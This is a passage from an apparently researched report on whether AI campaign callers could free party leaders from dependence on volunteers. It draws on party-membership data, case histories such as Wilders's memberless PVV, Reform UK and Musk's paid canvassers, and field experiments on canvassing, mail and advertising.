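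The differences are clear when the parties are grouped by family. The table shows van Haute's membership figures alongside the rules that Poguntke and colleagues coded. Both come from the same database but don't cover exactly the same parties.

| Party family | Members per 1,000 voters, average party | Members or supporters choose the leader | Leader has at least three of the five rights |
|---|---|---|---|
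| Social democratic | 6.1 | 61% | 39% |
| Christian democratic | 4.4 | 29% | 50% |
| Conservative | 4.3 | 40% | 70% |
| Liberal | 3.9 | 41% | 64% |
| Populist or radical right | 3.2 | 18% | 59% |
| Radical left | 2.9 | 23% | 31% |
| Green | 1.0 | 60% | 60% |

Green parties have the fewest members for their electorates, and most of them give their leaders several formal rights. Yet in the expert surveys they are the family in which activists have the most say over policy. Anyone judging by the size of the membership or by the rulebook would have guessed wrong. (The groups are small, with only ten Green parties, so the percentages are approximate.)

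The two studies agree about younger parties. These parties give their leaders more formal rights, and experts see them as more dominated by their leaders. Strom expected this, and it supports the idea that any effect of AI would appear first in new parties.

### What campaign workers want

If leaders do give way to volunteers, it matters whether the volunteers resemble the voters. May's law predicts that they do not, and the best evidence from an American campaign supports this. For *Party Activists as Campaign Advertisers* (2015), Ryan Enos and Eitan Hersh surveyed people who worked on Barack Obama's 2012 re-election campaign, with the campaign's cooperation. Many observers regarded the campaign as the best in the country at contacting voters directly, but the workers who talked to swing voters differed from them in age, education and other respects, held more extreme views and cared about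 different issues. The workers also often misjudged what mattered to voters.

Enos and Hersh described this as a principal–agent problem, the difficulty of getting people to act in your interests when theirs differ and you cannot always watch them. The campaign wanted its workers to say what would win over undecided voters, but the workers had joined because of their own convictions. The researchers found little evidence that the campaign had controlled this problem through the usual means, such as choosing and supervising its workers carefully.

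This supports the view that volunteers pull leaders away from the public. It also gives campaigns a reason other than cost to prefer AI callers, which, as Sifry noted, stay on message. But the survey cannot show that Obama conceded anything to these people. Volunteers with unusual views may have no effect on policy, as his supporters found in the 2008 surveillance dispute.

The finding also comes from one survey of one campaign, so it may not apply elsewhere. A presidential campaign attracts people from all over the country, and many are newcomers who have no vote on its policy. In a European party, a canvasser is more likely to be a member, and her opinions can reach the leader through a party conference as well as through her work.

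### When a party loses its workforce

American unions offer a rare chance to see what happens when a party loses much of its campaign labour for reasons largely outside its control. Unions supply the Democrats with volunteers, money and contact with voters. In much of the country, a union can sign a contract under which every worker it represents must pay a fee towards its costs. A right-to-work law bans such contracts, so workers can have the benefits without paying, which leaves the union with less money and fewer people.

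James Feigenbaum, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez and Vanessa Williamson (2018), in *From the Bargaining Table to the Ballot Box*, compared neighbouring counties on either side of a state border where only one state had passed a right-to-work law. Such counties tend to have similar economies and populations, so a gap that opens between them after the law passes is more likely to be due to it. Between 1980 and 2016, right-to-work laws cut the Democratic share of the presidential vote by about 3.5 percentage points. The party also lost ground in elections for Congress and governor, and turnout fell by 2 to 3 points.

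The vote may have shifted because unions gave less money to Democratic candidates after the laws passed and a smaller share of likely Democratic voters reported being contacted about voting. The laws later reduced the number of people from working-class jobs in state legislatures and Congress, and made state policy more conservative.

This is stronger evidence than a comparison of parties in different countries, because the laws changed at a known date in some counties but not in neighboring ones. But politicians who pass a right-to-work law often pass other conservative laws at about the same time, and these may also affect elections. The study also cannot separate the effect of unpaid work from that of money, because the law reduced both.

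The comparison with AI works only in part. When unions shrank, Democrats lost votes because they could not get all the work done, whereas a party that switches to AI still gets the work done and need not lose any votes. The effect on who holds office might carry over. Unions trained working-class people, promoted them as candidates and turned out votes for them. If a party stopped needing unions for labour, it would have less reason to listen when they proposed a candidate, even if the unions still existed. However, some of the shift in policy came from Republicans winning more often, and the study does not measure how much came from Democrats feeling freer to ignore unions.

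### Having members and needing them

The comparative studies mostly measure how many members a party has and what its rules allow them to do. The argument about volunteers depends on how much the leader would lose if members stopped working, which often doesn't match a party's size or rules. In the Western Balkans, parties have high membership because joining is a way to get a job or a public service, according to Hefele and Muzergues. There the members need the leader, and a large membership is a sign of the leader's power. Geert Wilders is the only member of his Dutch Freedom Party, so no other member can vote him out, but he would still depend on volunteers if his campaign used them.

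Measures of participation have similar problems. Van Haute reports that parties that give members more say over leaders and candidates do not clearly attract more members, and that their members are less active on average. Some may have joined to vote in a single leadership contest. Parties that offer a less demanding way to take part, such as registering as a supporter, have fewer members but more active ones. A party could therefore lose half its members but very little of the work they do. Schumacher and colleagues similarly note in a footnote that having fewer members need not mean that leaders dominate more, because the decision-making rules stay the same and the remaining members may be more active.

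A falling membership could strengthen the members who stay. Suppose a campaign needs 5,000 canvassers and its active membership drops from 20,000 to 6,000. If 2,000 members then stopped canvassing in protest, the campaign would have too few canvassers, whereas before the drop it would still have had plenty. AI would instead weaken members by reducing the number of canvassers the campaign needs. Membership figures for the past thirty years don't separate the effect of having fewer volunteers from the effect of needing fewer, because parties were also buying more advertising and hiring more staff.

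Cause and effect are just as hard to separate. Strong activists may keep a party loyal to its own voters, but a party founded to serve a particular group may attract both strong activists and loyal voters. Ideology affects the results too, since right-wing parties tend to have more dominant leaders. The studies adjust for some of these differences but cannot adjust for unmeasured ones.

A better test would follow the same parties over time and record how much of their campaign work volunteers did, what a substitute cost and how much the leaders conceded, but none of these datasets does that. The closest is Schumacher and Giger's comparison of 37 parties between 1990 and 2007, which included the change in each party's membership. Parties that lost more members did not become noticeably more or less dominated by their leaders. With so few parties, the test could easily miss a moderate effect.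 It also leaves out parties that closed or merged in between, as well as new parties, where losing the need for volunteers should matter most.

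## Case histories: parties and campaigns that stopped needing volunteers

Some parties and campaigns have already managed without volunteers. Their histories show what leaders did next, which the comparative data could not. The useful questions in each case are what replaced the volunteers' work, who paid for it, what leaders did with their freedom and what still held them back.

### Television and state money in Western Europe

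Katz and Mair, in *The Ascendancy of the Party in Public Office*, traced how Western Europe's established parties came to need their members less. They divided a party into its members and activists, its headquarters, and its MPs and ministers. When working men won the vote, the parties that represented them had many supporters but few rich ones. These parties raised money in small sums from a large membership, and in theory their MPs were the members' agents.

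Television replaced part of the members' work. Party newspapers had needed people to publish, subsidise and distribute them, but a leader could reach voters on television without any organisation. Campaigns became national, and local branches had less to contribute. Influence shifted from amateurs to pollsters and other hired specialists.

Public money replaced much of what parties had received from their members. From the 1960s, European states began to subsidise parties, usually starting with their parliamentary groups, and parliaments themselves voted on the amounts. The share of party staff who worked in parliamentary offices rose from just over a quarter in the 1960s and 1970s to just over half by the late 1980s. In Denmark and Ireland it rose from zero to more than two-thirds, while in the Netherlands it barely changed.

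MPs also took more seats on their parties' national executives. Few leaders tried to get rid of their members, though, because they could not easily cut off the membership they had inherited, and a large one made a party look legitimate. Katz and Mair saw the wish for legitimacy behind Labour's recruitment drive after Tony Blair became leader. Many leaders preferred to give every member a postal vote, which weakened the organised militants. Some also let local branches run local affairs and choose parliamentary candidates, while deciding national policy themselves. A branch that chose its candidate could still drop its MP, even if the party hardly needed its members to deliver leaflets.

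Katz and Mair called the kind of party that emerged the "cartel party". *The Cartel Party Thesis* (2009) restates their claim that parties increasingly behave like firms in a cartel. The parties share out the state's resources and compete less over policy, until rival leaders have more in common with one another than with their own followers. On this account, the main check left is voters, who come to resent the arrangement and can turn to parties that attack the whole establishment.

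The thesis remains influential, as Martin and Krouwel acknowledge in *From cartel to crusade* (2026), but it has many critics. The Dutch political scientist Ruud Koole objected that a cartel is a relationship among parties, so the term cannot describe how any single party is organised. Others argue that a cartel would collapse, because a party could win votes from the rest by breaking ranks and offering voters what they wanted.

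Subsidies do not seem to have kept new parties out of European politics in general, although *The negative effect of state funding on electoral support of new parties* (2025) reports that they reduced support for new parties in post-communist countries. *Where Are the Disgruntled Voters?* (2010) compared turnout, the stability of votes and public opinion before and after public funding began, and found no sign that funding had worsened relations between voters and parties.

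These objections mostly concern collusion between parties. They do less to weaken the claim that leaders came to depend less on their members, but the evidence for that claim consists of budgets, staff numbers and committee seats, and does not show that leaders conceded less on policy. Members were changing too. Katz and Mair thought that better-educated people were less willing to follow orders, and that as class loyalties weakened, the members who stayed cared more about ideological purity. Such members were harder to please, which gave leaders another reason to look elsewhere for help.

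### The agents who bought votes

Voters do not always lose when party leaders drop their campaign workers. In nineteenth-century Britain and the United States, many candidates relied on local agents who knew the voters personally and bought their votes with cash, drink, favours or city jobs. Unlike volunteers, these agents expected a reward, but leaders depended on them in much the same way. Stokes, Dunning and colleagues (2013) called them brokers in *Brokers, Voters, and Clientelism* and explained why party leaders turned against them.

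Unlike the party leader, a broker knows which voters need persuading. The leader wants to spend money on people who might vote either way, but the broker prefers to spend it on friends and loyal supporters, who are easier to gather and make him look powerful. He may also keep some for himself. In a small town, the leader tolerates this because nobody else can deliver the votes. As the electorate grows, the party needs more brokers, and each bribe costs more as voters get richer, while a speech printed in the newspapers reaches the extra voters for almost nothing.

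The British electorate grew from about 1.4 million before the Reform Act of 1867 to about 5.7 million after that of 1884. Parliament introduced the secret ballot in 1872, so an agent who bribed a voter could no longer check how he had voted. In 1883 it capped candidates' spending and banned paid canvassers. Volunteers, who joined party associations in large numbers, took over much of the work. Paying someone to canvass for a candidate is still an offence in Britain.

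The law therefore helped to create the dependence on volunteers that AI may now end. Paid canvassing is one of the cheaper ways to win votes with money, so banning it makes those votes more expensive and gives volunteers more leverage. Whether AI removes that leverage will depend partly on whether lawmakers treat an AI caller as a paid canvasser.

American brokers lasted longer. Tammany Hall, the Democratic organisation that dominated New York City politics, kept its power well into the twentieth century, partly because it controlled city jobs. Civil service examinations ended its control of many of those jobs, and primary elections weakened its influence over nominations.

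Losing the brokers probably improved accountability. In an earlier article, Stokes called machine politics "perverse accountability" because the party watches how people vote and punishes those who don't support it. Voters who no longer fear a broker can judge politicians on their record. But the machines had also found work and help for poor immigrants, who may have had less influence without them. Turnout in US presidential elections fell from about 79 per cent in 1896 to about 49 per cent in 1920. Historians give several reasons, including registration rules, the exclusion of black voters in the South, and newly enfranchised women who had not yet formed the habit of voting. The brokers' decline therefore explains only part of the fall, and how much is unknown.

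### Geert Wilders's party of one

Geert Wilders, an MP who had left the conservative-liberal VVD, founded the Dutch Freedom Party (PVV) in 2006 and has never opened it to members. Its only formal members are Wilders and a foundation called Group Wilders (Mazzoleni and Voerman 2017, *Memberless parties*). Wilders first said that extremists and troublemakers might join. His colleague Martin Bosma later argued on principle that a layer of members disrupts democracy and that a leader should answer directly to the voters.

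Wilders relies on publicity for the work that members do in other parties. He says something outrageous, usually about Islam, and journalists report it. He also posts on social media and mostly declines to explain himself further. The Dutch electoral system makes this easier because the whole country is one constituency, so candidates lower down the list win seats on the strength of the leader's name. Where each candidate has to win a district, as in Britain, a party needs local campaigners.

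Donors pay for much of this through a foundation, which did not have to name them when Mazzoleni and Voerman were writing. The state funds the PVV's parliamentary group, but Dutch law gives other subsidies only to parties with members. Wilders has turned down both that public money and membership fees to keep control of the party.

Geert Wilders personally chooses the PVV's parliamentary candidates and has the last word on its manifestos, according to Darroch's *VVD and CDA cast doubt on bill to force parties to admit members* (2026). He long kept the party small on purpose, entering local elections in only two of some 400 municipalities. In 2012 he withdrew his support from a minority government. In June 2025 he pulled out of a four-party coalition in which the PVV was the largest party, and even his closest allies there criticised him, according to The Irish Times' *Geert Wilders gambles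 on election at the risk of losing political allies* (2025).

Wilders's elected representatives have resisted him. By early 2015 dozens of them, at every level of government, had left the party. Mazzoleni and Voerman observed that anyone who disagreed could only leave, because the party had no procedure for settling disputes. Vossen drew partly on interviews with such dissidents for *Een uniek experiment*. He granted that they might not be reliable witnesses, but thought that their accounts and the work of investigative journalists together gave a firm enough basis for analysis.

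The largest break followed the election of October 2025, in which the PVV fell from 37 seats to 26. On 20 January 2026 seven of its MPs left. Their leader, Gidi Markuszower, said Wilders had refused to discuss a four-point plan that included a membership system, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch far-right PVV falls apart, seven MPs form new party* (2026). They also complained that the election campaign had stalled because Wilders "could not be bothered any more". Wilders said they had threatened to leave unless he handed over the leadership by July. The House of Representatives' *Distribution of seats Plenary Hall* (2026) lists 19 seats for the PVV and seven for Group Markuszower.

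Geert Wilders lost over a quarter of his MPs in a day, which Reuters' *Lawmakers quit Dutch far right leader Wilders' faction in threat to leadership* (2026) calls the most serious challenge to his control since he founded the PVV. The party was already slipping in the polls, and Brussels Signal's *Dutch PVV party crashes in polls after MPs break away* (2026) reports a further fall afterwards. Losing the MPs was a far heavier penalty than any canvassers' boycott, but Wilders stayed on as leader and rejected the dissenters' call to work with the incoming coalition.

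The rebels seem to have learned a lesson about organisation. When they launched their own party, De Nederlandse Alliantie, in April, they appealed for people to join as members. The Dutch blog GeenStijl reproduces the appeal in *Nieuwe partij Gidi Markuszower heet DE NEDERLANDSE ALLIANTIE (DNA)*.

Wilders has no easy way to keep local representatives in the party either. In 2026 the PVV came first in council elections in the small municipality of Pekela, and its councillors had a chance to govern with the Socialist Party. The Socialists' national leader objected, so the councillors left the national PVV and governed as the "Pekelder PVV". One of them later quit because he had signed up for the PVV, not a local party, according to GeenStijl's *Raadslid van PVV afgesplitste PVV-afdeling Pekela splitst af van Pekelder PVV*.

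A bill proposed by two parties, D66 and Pro, could limit Wilders by requiring every party to admit members and give them a say in policy and candidates. Darroch reported on 4 December 2026 that the bill was in trouble because the VVD and the Christian democratic CDA worried that it could lead to parties being shut out of elections. Wilders calls it a ban on the PVV, but Markuszower is inclined to vote for it.

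### Parties with an owner

The Lega dei Ticinesi, a party in the Swiss canton of Ticino, had no members apart from its president, Giuliano Bignasca, for 22 years. He was a property and construction businessman, and the party did much of its campaigning through his free weekly newspaper. The party's statutes made a general assembly its supreme body, but Mazzoleni and Voerman found that the assembly had never met. Few people rebelled, and those who did had to leave, though Bignasca tolerated some moderates, including a long-serving member of the canton's government. When he died in 2013, his brother inherited the party label, and the Lega still won about 28 per cent in the cantonal election two years later.

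Silvio Berlusconi launched Forza Italia in January 1994 and won Italy's general election that March. Managers from Publitalia, his advertising company, did much of the organising, and his three national television channels gave him publicity. Mazzoleni and Voerman class Forza Italia as a business-firm party, one that an entrepreneur sets up and runs with private resources and in which most members hold some public office. Berlusconi never faced a leadership contest within the party, but the Northern League, a coalition partner, brought down his first government before the end of 1994.

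After losing the 1996 election, Silvio Berlusconi began recruiting members and opening branches for Forza Italia, which suggests that television had not replaced everything that members and branches do for a party. Parties built around one person tend to do worse in local elections, where the leader is not on the ballot. Berlusconi led the party until he died in 2023, when it owed him about €90 million.

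Reform UK kept the same leader when its ownership changed. It began as the Brexit Party, a limited company in which Nigel Farage held most of the shares. Supporters could pay £25 to register but had no vote on anything. In May 2019, a few weeks after its launch, it came first in the UK's European Parliament election. That November, Farage decided not to contest the 317 seats that the Conservatives had won in 2017. His supporters and candidates, some of whom were already campaigning, had no say in the decision.

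In February 2025 Farage gave up his shares, and the party passed to a non-profit company with no shareholders. Its new constitution lets members remove the leader, but half of them must first write to the chairman to request a vote. On the membership figure given earlier, that would take more than 134,000 letters. Members also elect some of the party's governing board. In August 2025 they elected Gawain Towler, a former head of press whom the party had sacked the year before.

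Reform UK's leadership still had plenty of power. In March 2025 the party suspended Rupert Lowe, one of its five MPs, a day after the Daily Mail published his criticisms of Farage. Party officials cited allegations of bullying and threats, which Lowe denied. Prosecutors later brought no charges.

Unlike Wilders, Farage has to win seats one district at a time, in a country that bans paid canvassers. His party, Reform UK, has recruited heavily and opened hundreds of branches, although it also takes very large donations, including £9 million from the investor Christopher Harborne in 2025. Reform UK shows that a leader can own a party and still need volunteers. Giving members formal rights did little to weaken Farage's control, and it is too early to know whether his need for their work will do more.

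### Elon Musk's door-knockers

In the United States a single donor can now pay for a large share of a candidate's canvassing. Super PACs may raise unlimited sums, but the law restricts how far they can coordinate their advertising with a candidate. In March 2024 the Federal Election Commission told Texas Majority PAC, a Democratic group, that the coordination limits did not apply to canvassing, because knocking on doors is not a "public communication". A campaign could now share its plans with an outside group and leave the canvassing to it.

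Donald Trump's campaign used this freedom more than the Democrats did. It kept a smaller programme of trained volunteers and left much of the mass canvassing in swing states to outside groups. The best known, America PAC, received more than $200 million from Musk and hired contractors, who hired canvassers.

The work was often poor. The Guardian reported in October 2024 that the canvassing app had flagged about a quarter of the group's visits in Arizona and Nevada as possibly fake. WIRED reported that canvassers in Michigan rode in the back of a van without seats, and that managers warned them they might have to pay their own hotel bills if they missed their quotas. Some had not known they would be working to elect Trump. Like the vote-buying agents, these workers knew things that the people paying them could not easily find out, a problem that software would remove by making the calls itself.

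Trump won every swing state, but that is weak evidence about whether the canvassing worked. Field experiments are a better guide to whether paid visits win votes.

Trump's concession went to Elon Musk, who had paid for the canvassing. A week after the 2024 election, Trump named him as one of two leaders of a new Department of Government Efficiency, which later cut federal staff and spending. The canvassers received wages but had no claim on Trump.

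Musk's influence had limits too. In June 2025 he attacked Trump's tax and spending bill, said that Trump would have lost without him and threatened to fund challengers to Republicans who voted for it. Congress passed the bill and Trump signed it on 4 July. Musk was in the position that Strom described for volunteers, because Trump had already won the election. But Musk could still threaten to spend money in the next one, and a volunteer could make a comparable threat only by organising many thousands of others.

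### Two leaders who needed their supporters

*Welcome to the party* contrasts the PVV with Labour under Jeremy Corbyn, which became one of the largest membership parties in Europe. In June 2016, days after the UK voted to leave the European Union, Labour MPs passed a motion of no confidence in him by 172 votes to 40. Most of his shadow cabinet resigned. But the motion was not binding under the party's rules, and only a vote of the members could replace him.

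More than 100,000 people joined Labour in the month after the Brexit referendum, most of them to defend Corbyn, taking the membership above 500,000. Some of his opponents tried to get round the members by arguing that he needed nominations from a fifth of Labour's MPs, which he might not have found. The party's national executive ruled by 18 votes to 14 that he did not. It also limited the vote to people who had been members for at least six months, and the Court of Appeal upheld this. Corbyn still won with 62 per cent of the vote.

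Labour's members kept their leader in place against opposition from the party's MPs. Whether that improved accountability depends on whether he should have answered to the members or to the MPs, who had been elected by millions of voters. Labour gained 30 seats in 2017, but in 2019 it won fewer than at any election since 1935.

Corbyn did not always do what the members wanted either. Surveys in 2018 and 2019 found a large majority of them favoured another referendum on Brexit. He moved slowly towards supporting one, and in September 2019 the party conference backed his refusal to commit Labour in advance to campaigning for Remain.

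The members' votes saved him. Many of his supporters also canvassed, especially in marginal seats in 2017, but software that took over their shifts would not have taken away their votes in 2016.

Zohran Mamdani's campaign for mayor of New York comes closer to a test of volunteer labour itself. Mamdani, a state legislator and member of the Democratic Socialists of America (DSA), started the 2025 Democratic primary far behind Andrew Cuomo, a former governor. A super PAC spent more than $20 million to help Cuomo, while tens of thousands of volunteers knocked on doors for Mamdani. Mamdani won the primary and then the general election, by which time his campaign counted more than 100,000 volunteers.

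New York City's campaign finance rules made those volunteers more valuable. The city matches small donations with public money at eight dollars to one, but candidates who accept it must keep within a spending limit. In March 2025 Mamdani said he had raised all he could use and asked supporters to stop giving money and volunteer instead. Once he reached the limit, he could not pay for more canvassing, though an outside group could. Cheap software would let a candidate in his position do much more before reaching the limit.

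Mamdani's supporters got some things quickly. The day after taking office on 1 January 2026, he created an Office of Mass Engagement and put his campaign's field director, Tascha Van Auken, in charge. A week later Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to pay for the first two years of free child care for two-year-olds, part of the universal child care he had promised. But he had chosen that platform before most of the volunteers signed up, and they wanted the same things he did, so it is hard to call these concessions.

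When they disagreed, he usually prevailed. He kept his predecessor's police commissioner, Jessica Tisch, despite objections from many on the left. In November 2025 he asked the New York chapter of the DSA not to endorse a challenger to Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives, and its members voted as he wished. This fits Michels's argument that leaders come to dominate the organisations they lead. Volunteers may be reluctant to weaken a leader they have put in office, and his next election was four years away.

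### What a handful of cases can establish

Cases like these can disprove a general rule. The PVV won the most seats in the 2023 Dutch election, so a party can succeed without members. Wilders's MPs could still abandon him, so a leader without members still depends on other people's support. Corbyn's survival and the brokers' decline show that the people who check a leader do not always represent the voters.

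These case histories cannot show how common these outcomes are, because writers choose striking cases. Wilders and Berlusconi are famous because they succeeded, while entrepreneurs whose parties collapsed within a year get less attention. A fair count would have to include every party founded without members, even those that failed.

Cause is also hard to establish. Wilders and Bignasca did without members because they wanted control, so their behaviour reflects that wish as much as the effect of not needing members. In Western Europe, television, subsidies, rising education and weaker class loyalties all arrived over the same decades, so their effects are difficult to separate. Reform UK can be compared before and after it changed its rules, but it was also growing fast, which would have changed its leader's position anyway.

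None of the substitutes in these cases worked exactly as AI might. Television broadcast to everyone at once, but volunteers still had to talk with voters at the door. Musk's canvassers could have those conversations, but they were expensive and sometimes faked them. The closest match to AI would be a party whose volunteers had won real concessions, then lost their leverage when software took over their shifts. The best evidence would be a note in which a party leader wrote, at the time, that a demand was no longer worth granting because the calls would be made anyway. None of these histories includes such a note.

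## Field experiments: door-knocking compared with calls, mail, television and online ads

To decide whether a demand from her volunteers is worth granting, a leader has to estimate how many votes their work brings in. For most of the twentieth century, nobody could tell her. Before the American election of 1924, the League of Women Voters canvassed door to door and two million Boy Scouts reminded citizens to vote. Turnout rose in some states, but *Field Experiments on Voter Mobilization* quotes the political scientist Harold Gosnell admitting that he did not know whether these efforts had caused the rise.

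Since 1998, political scientists have run hundreds of experiments on how campaign contact affects voters. On average, a conversation at the door increases turnout, though by less than the first experiments suggested. In a general election, it rarely changes which candidate people vote for.

### How a campaign experiment works

Researchers start with a list of registered voters and randomly assign each one to a treatment group, which the campaign tries to contact, or to a control group, which it leaves alone. News, weather and other campaigns affect both groups alike, so a gap in turnout too large for chance to explain must come from the contact. American states keep public records of who voted, which lets researchers check turnout without asking anyone. But how people voted is secret, so experiments on persuasion have to use surveys or compare the results of whole precincts.

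Most people on the list never speak to a canvasser. In 2001 the political scientists Donald Green, Alan Gerber and David Nickerson ran trials in six American cities, including Detroit and Minneapolis. Canvassers reached between 14 and 45 per cent of the households, depending on the city, according to J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials. Comparing only those households with the control group would be misleading, because people who answer the door tend to be settled residents who vote more anyway. Researchers use the whole treatment group and then adjust:

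effect per person reached = gap in turnout between the two groups ÷ share of the treatment group reached

Suppose turnout is 50.9 per cent in the treatment group and 50 per cent in the control group, and canvassers spoke to 30 per cent of the treatment group. If the other 70 per cent heard nothing, the whole 0.9-point gap comes from the people who had a conversation. The effect on them is 0.9 ÷ 0.3, or 3 points, which means one extra voter for about every 33 conversations. In the six cities the effect was 7.1 points, or one extra voter for every 14 conversations.

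The calculation is wrong if an unanswered knock also has an effect, for example because the canvasser leaves a leaflet. Some researchers avoid this by having canvassers knock on every door and talk about an unrelated subject at half of them. They can then compare people who opened the door and heard the campaign message with people who opened it and heard about the other subject.

Either method measures the effect only on people canvassers can reach, who may differ from everyone else. *Bridging Local and Population Causal Effects* (2026) reanalyzes 18,933 household records from the six cities to estimate the effect a visit would have on everyone, using people's voting records from 1999 and 2000 to help predict who can be reached and who responds. A campaign deciding what its volunteers are worth needs only the effect on people they can reach, since volunteers cannot win over someone who never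 comes to the door.

### What gets people to the polls

Gerber and Green started this research with an experiment in New Haven, Connecticut, before the November 1998 election, and published it in 2000. They assigned about 30,000 registered voters to receive a visit, a phone call, up to three pieces of mail, some combination of these, or nothing. All the messages urged people to vote but favoured no party. Visits raised turnout by about 9 percentage points among the people reached, and each piece of mail raised it by about half a point. Phone calls from a commercial firm did not raise turnout. Kosuke Imai, another political scientist, later found errors in how they had carried out the phone assignment and argued that the calls had worked. Gerber and Green corrected their data and stood by their conclusion.

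Their early handbook for campaigners estimated that canvassing produced one vote for every 14 people contacted, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cost of Door-to-Door Canvassing Is $19 Per Vote, Research Finds*. That estimate relied on low-profile local elections, which researchers prefer because they can detect an effect with fewer voters. In *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience*, Mann and Haenschen divided 240 American experiments from a later edition of the handbook into those conducted in even-year general elections, when voters choose the House of Representatives, and those conducted in all other elections. Every method they could compare was between 33 and 76 per cent less effective in the general elections.

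The table gives their estimates. For canvassing and calls, the first two columns show the effect per person reached. For mail and texts, they show the effect per person sent a message, because nobody knows who read it. The last column makes the methods comparable by multiplying the general-election effect by the share of people that campaigns usually reach.

| Method | Other elections (points) | Even-year general elections (points) | Share reached | Extra voters per 100,000 people targeted in a general election |
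|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canvassing | 4.58 | 3.05 | 25–30% | 760–920 |
| Calls by volunteers | 3.62 | 2.28 | 10–12% | 230–270 |
| Calls by paid callers | 1.66 | 0.74 | 6% | 40 |
| Mail using social pressure | 2.45 | 1.38 | n/a | 1,380 |
| Other mail | 0.46 | 0.28 | n/a | 280 |
| Texts to strangers | 0.58 | 0.22 | n/a | 220 |

Mann and Haenschen suggest two reasons for the weaker effects in general elections. Almost everyone with any interest in politics already votes in them, and the rest are hard to mobilize. Other campaigns are also contacting the control group, so an experiment measures the effect of a third or tenth contact, whereas in a low-profile local election it may measure the effect of the first.

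Social pressure mail is the most effective method once the share of people reached is taken into account. These letters tell recipients that voting is a matter of public record, and sometimes list whether they and their neighbours voted. In Michigan in 2006, a letter that included such a list raised turnout in a primary by about 8 percentage points. Canvassers would have to reach more than 45 per cent of the people on their list to match the average social pressure letter in a general election. Few campaigns manage that. The Southern Poverty Law Center had 18,869 conversations from 52,312 visits in Jackson, Mississippi, a rate of 36 per cent (SPLC 2019). Social pressure annoys people, though, and a candidate has more reason than a researcher to fear a backlash.

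These averages have weaknesses. Many of the canvassing and phone experiments are old, from a time when people were more likely to answer the door or the phone. Response rates at professional phone centres fell from 36 per cent in 1997 to 6 per cent in 2018. Only 40 of the 240 experiments took place in presidential elections, and only eight of those tested canvassing. Groups that run experiments also withhold some results, so the published record leaves out failures and perhaps some successes that they did not want rivals to copy.

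Trials from the 2024 and 2025 elections mostly confirm that cheap contact has small effects. FLIP NC's *2024 Voter Outreach Analysis* estimates that the Democratic group's texts to more than a million North Carolinians added about 5,000 net votes, or half a vote per hundred people, while the effects of its canvassing were within the margin of error. Ray's *Several null effects from recent postcard experiments* (2025) reports that postcards did little to change voters' behaviour in 2024, including among Pennsylvania Republicans who often skip elections. The Pennsylvania experiment sent postcards to only 1,613 people, too few to detect an effect of a point or so. Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* reports that a campaign to build trust in elections among conservative Texans did not raise their turnout.

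Volunteers' handwritten letters did somewhat better. *2024 General Election*, Vote Forward's assessment of its own letter-writing programme, reports a measurable effect on overseas voters and people who seldom vote, though a smaller one than in 2020. The group now plans to concentrate on low-turnout elections. *Keeping the Parties Going 2024* (2025), When We All Vote's assessment of its own work, describes a trial in which events near early-voting sites, combined with advertising and other contact, also increased turnout. The programme cost between $19 and $26 for each additional vote and worked best on people under 35 and the newly registered.

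Online advertising reaches far more people than volunteers can, but a large experiment found that it had little effect on turnout. In 2020 Minali Aggarwal and colleagues studied an eight-month, $8.9 million programme of social media advertisements against Donald Trump. It covered 2 million voters whom the advertisers considered persuadable, in five closely contested states. On average the programme neither raised nor lowered turnout. It seemed to raise turnout by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and lower it by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump, but the difference was only just larger than chance would explain. The researchers used official turnout records, so they could not tell whether the advertisements changed anyone's choice of candidate.

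Canvassing may raise turnout less in Europe than in the United States. In *Is Door-to-Door Canvassing Effective in Europe?*, Yosef Bhatti and colleagues pooled experiments from six European countries and found a substantially smaller effect, and their own two new trials in Denmark found none. The effect was not strongly related to a place's turnout, so the fact that more Europeans already vote may not explain the difference. They stressed that the European estimates were uncertain. In Italy, Cantoni and Pons randomly assigned 26,000 voters before the 2014 local elections for *Do Interactions with Candidates Increase Voter Support and Participation?* and found that visits from canvassers raised turnout by 1.8 percentage points.

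### Changing how people vote

Converting an opponent changes the margin by two votes, while getting a supporter to the polls changes it by one, so persuasion could be worth more than turnout. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman 2017, published in the *American Political Science Review* in 2018) pooled 40 earlier field experiments on persuasion and added nine new ones. Its best estimate of the persuasive effect of campaign contact close to a general election was zero. Across the earlier experiments, mail, calls, visits and advertisements in the last two months won over about one voter in 800, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading of the data.

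The earlier experiments on personal contact were too small to rule out a useful effect. Kalla and Broockman therefore worked with Working America, a labour organisation that sends canvassers to voters' doors, in two elections in 2015 and in the 2016 general election. Voters first took an online survey that did not mention the canvassing. Canvassers then talked with some of them about the candidates and with others about something else, and all of them took another survey afterwards. These experiments provided about nine times as much evidence on personal contact close to a general election as all earlier studies combined. The pooled estimate was a gain of 0.58 points, with a plausible range from a loss of half a point to a gain of 1.66.

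They attributed this to party labels. By the last weeks of an American general election, voters know which candidate belongs to their party and have heard both sides' arguments, so a canvasser has little to add. If that is right, persuasion should work earlier in the year and in contests where every candidate belongs to the same party.

In late August 2016, Working America's conversations with voters in Ohio raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate. By election day those voters had drifted back, and the same conversations in the autumn had no effect. There is also fairly good evidence that canvassing can persuade voters when party labels don't distinguish the options. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, support for Working America's candidate rose by 11 points among people its canvassers had spoken to a week earlier. It was still about nine points higher in the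 final week, though by then the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. Campaigns on ballot measures, where voters decide a policy question directly, shifted votes by about 3 points on average.

There were exceptions in general elections too. Working America used its early experiments to find the kinds of voter who responded, then concentrated on them. According to Kalla and Broockman's summary for campaigners, in one state this added 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race, compared with choosing targets from polls and intuition. The evidence is weaker because those later visits were not assigned at random. Few campaigns could afford the method.

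The effect of television advertising also fades. In 2006 Rick Perry, the governor of Texas, let researchers choose at random when and where his campaign ran its first advertisements. His support rose by about 5 points where the advertisements had just aired, but the gain disappeared within a week. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck later tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 survey experiments and found an average effect of under one point on how people intended to vote. Advertising seems to matter more where voters know less about the candidates. John Sides, Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw compared American counties between 2000 and 2018 and found larger effects in contests for lower offices than for president. This was a statistical comparison of real elections, which needs stronger assumptions than an experiment.

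### The French exception

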